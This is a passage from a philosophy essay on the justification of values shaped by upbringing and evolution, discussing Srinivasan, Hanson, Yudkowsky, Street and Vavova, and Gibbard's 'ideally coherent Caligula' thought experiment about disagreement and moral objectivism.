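Srinivasan does not think this answers the challenge. Ancient sceptics did not have to believe the premises of their arguments, because they borrowed them from the people they were arguing with. If the mother accepts Koon's principle, her own standards may still count against her values, even though a sceptic could not prove the principle to her.

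Someone whose history shaped both her values and her judgement might still be justified in keeping a value if she may sometimes use it to dismiss evidence against it. Srinivasan imagines you learn that your friend Robert, whose judgement you have always respected, thinks homosexuality is immoral. You talk it over and find no further premise that you disagree about. It seems reasonable to conclude that something has impaired his judgement on this question, even though your only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality is not immoral.

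This seems right about Robert, but the man from the feud could treat a friend the same way. If they agree about everything except the family in the next valley, he could conclude the friend has a blind spot. Calling the man unlucky in his values won't help, because he will think he is the lucky one. He would do better to look for values he and his friend share that bear on the hatred, and to dismiss his friend's view only if there are none.

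### Choosing between one's causes

Someone who accepts that all her values have causes may still want to favor some of those causes over others. Hanson, in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, asks which of the influences that made us we should embrace and which we should reject as random errors. He is mainly interested in situations very unlike our own, such as those of the distant future. Our values give clear guidance about familiar choices, but people extend them to strange ones in different ways. We can look for patterns in our past choices and intuitions, as a scientist fits a smooth curve to scattered measurements, but we must then decide which points to treat as mistakes.

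At one extreme, a person could embrace every influence. If she chose an option only because somebody mentioned it first, that choice would become part of what she values, and she would try to make her later choices fit it. At the other extreme, she could see herself as a product of natural selection on both genes and culture, and take success in that competition as her only basic aim. She would then reject as an error anything in herself that did not help her descendants succeed in the long run.

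Most people accept some influences and reject others, usually by following those around them. Hanson finds no satisfactory principle for deciding which to accept. He also finds it hard to accept every random influence, so he leans towards natural selection, though he grants that this may feel awkward.

One reader asked Hanson to imagine two futures. In one, our descendants are small rodents that cannot think, but aliens adore them and carry them all over the galaxy. In the other, our descendants are intelligent, but they are few and confined to Earth. The rodents are far more successful by the standard of natural selection, yet the reader expected Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants. Anyone with that preference cares about what their descendants are like as well as how many there are. Hanson could accept the rodents, but he would then need a reason to want that result.

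The fact that natural selection made him cannot be the reason, because his parents, his teachers and many accidents also made him, and nothing in this history shows that he should side with selection over the other causes. Selection's effects are not his aims, so he would have to adopt them. He would do so because he already values having a simple principle and dislikes being at the mercy of chance, and these preferences have histories too. Yudkowsky makes the same point about his teenage self in *Rebelling Within Nature*, and adds that even our sense of what is simple comes from evolution.

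Another reader told Hanson that you can consistently call your values an accident of biology, time and place and still apply them to the distant future. The reader thought that, unless there are moral facts independent of anyone's mind, whether to apply them is simply a choice, with no right answer to discover.

Someone who examines each value in light of their other values doesn't need a general rule about which influences to embrace. We have no general rule for which memories to trust, but we can still discover that one is wrong. The mother can decide that her parents were right to teach her patience and wrong to teach her to worry about the neighbours. If her daughter decides not to have children, the mother need not regard her own devotion as an error. Hanson's worry is more serious for choices unlike any we have faced, where people who agree about daughters and neighbours may find that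 their values lead them to very different conclusions.

### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly and has no values that conflict with his cruelty. However long he examines each of his values in light of the rest, he will go on torturing people.

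Yudkowsky's approach does not imply that Caligula's values are good, because Yudkowsky denies that consistency is a sign of truth. But it gives Caligula no reason to change. A traveller with a fantasy map eventually discovers the error by walking into a river that is not on it, but Caligula gets no such correction from experience, because his victims scream as he expected and hoped.

Street accepts the uncomfortable result that this Caligula has most reason to torture people, since his cruelty survives scrutiny in light of his other attitudes. She adds that real human beings are very unlike him. The actual emperor presumably had fears, attachments and some sympathy, and if his cruelty conflicted with these, he may have had reasons to stop that he never noticed. Street gives up only the claim that the imaginary Caligula is making a mistake. We still have every reason to lock him up, because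 our reasons depend on our own values.

An objectivist will say that this concedes too much. On her view, a victim's agony is a reason for Caligula to stop, even if he could never recognize it as one. This is closer to what most people think about cruelty. It won't help the victims, though, because Caligula is unmoved by their suffering and won't be moved by an objective reason either.

The objectivist also has to explain why she thinks her own values are better than his. Vavova reports Street's argument that infinitely many systems of values are coherent, so it would be a striking coincidence if one's own were the true one. Vavova replies that infinitely many sets of beliefs about anything are coherent and false, so this is a general sceptical problem rather than a special one for objectivists about value. This reply is fair, although we can test many of our other beliefs by making predictions.

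Disagreeing with Caligula should not worry us much. Vavova compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne agrees with you about every other moral and political question, Beth disagrees with you about many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees with you about every moral question. Anne's disagreement is the best evidence that you have made a mistake, because you and she share many views that you can use to work out who is right. You share nothing with Clarisse that would help. By the same reasoning, Caligula has no cause to worry about disagreeing with us. The mother should be more troubled by a friend who loves her own daughter just as much, faced the same orthodontist's bill, and sent the money to the sick child instead, than by Caligula.
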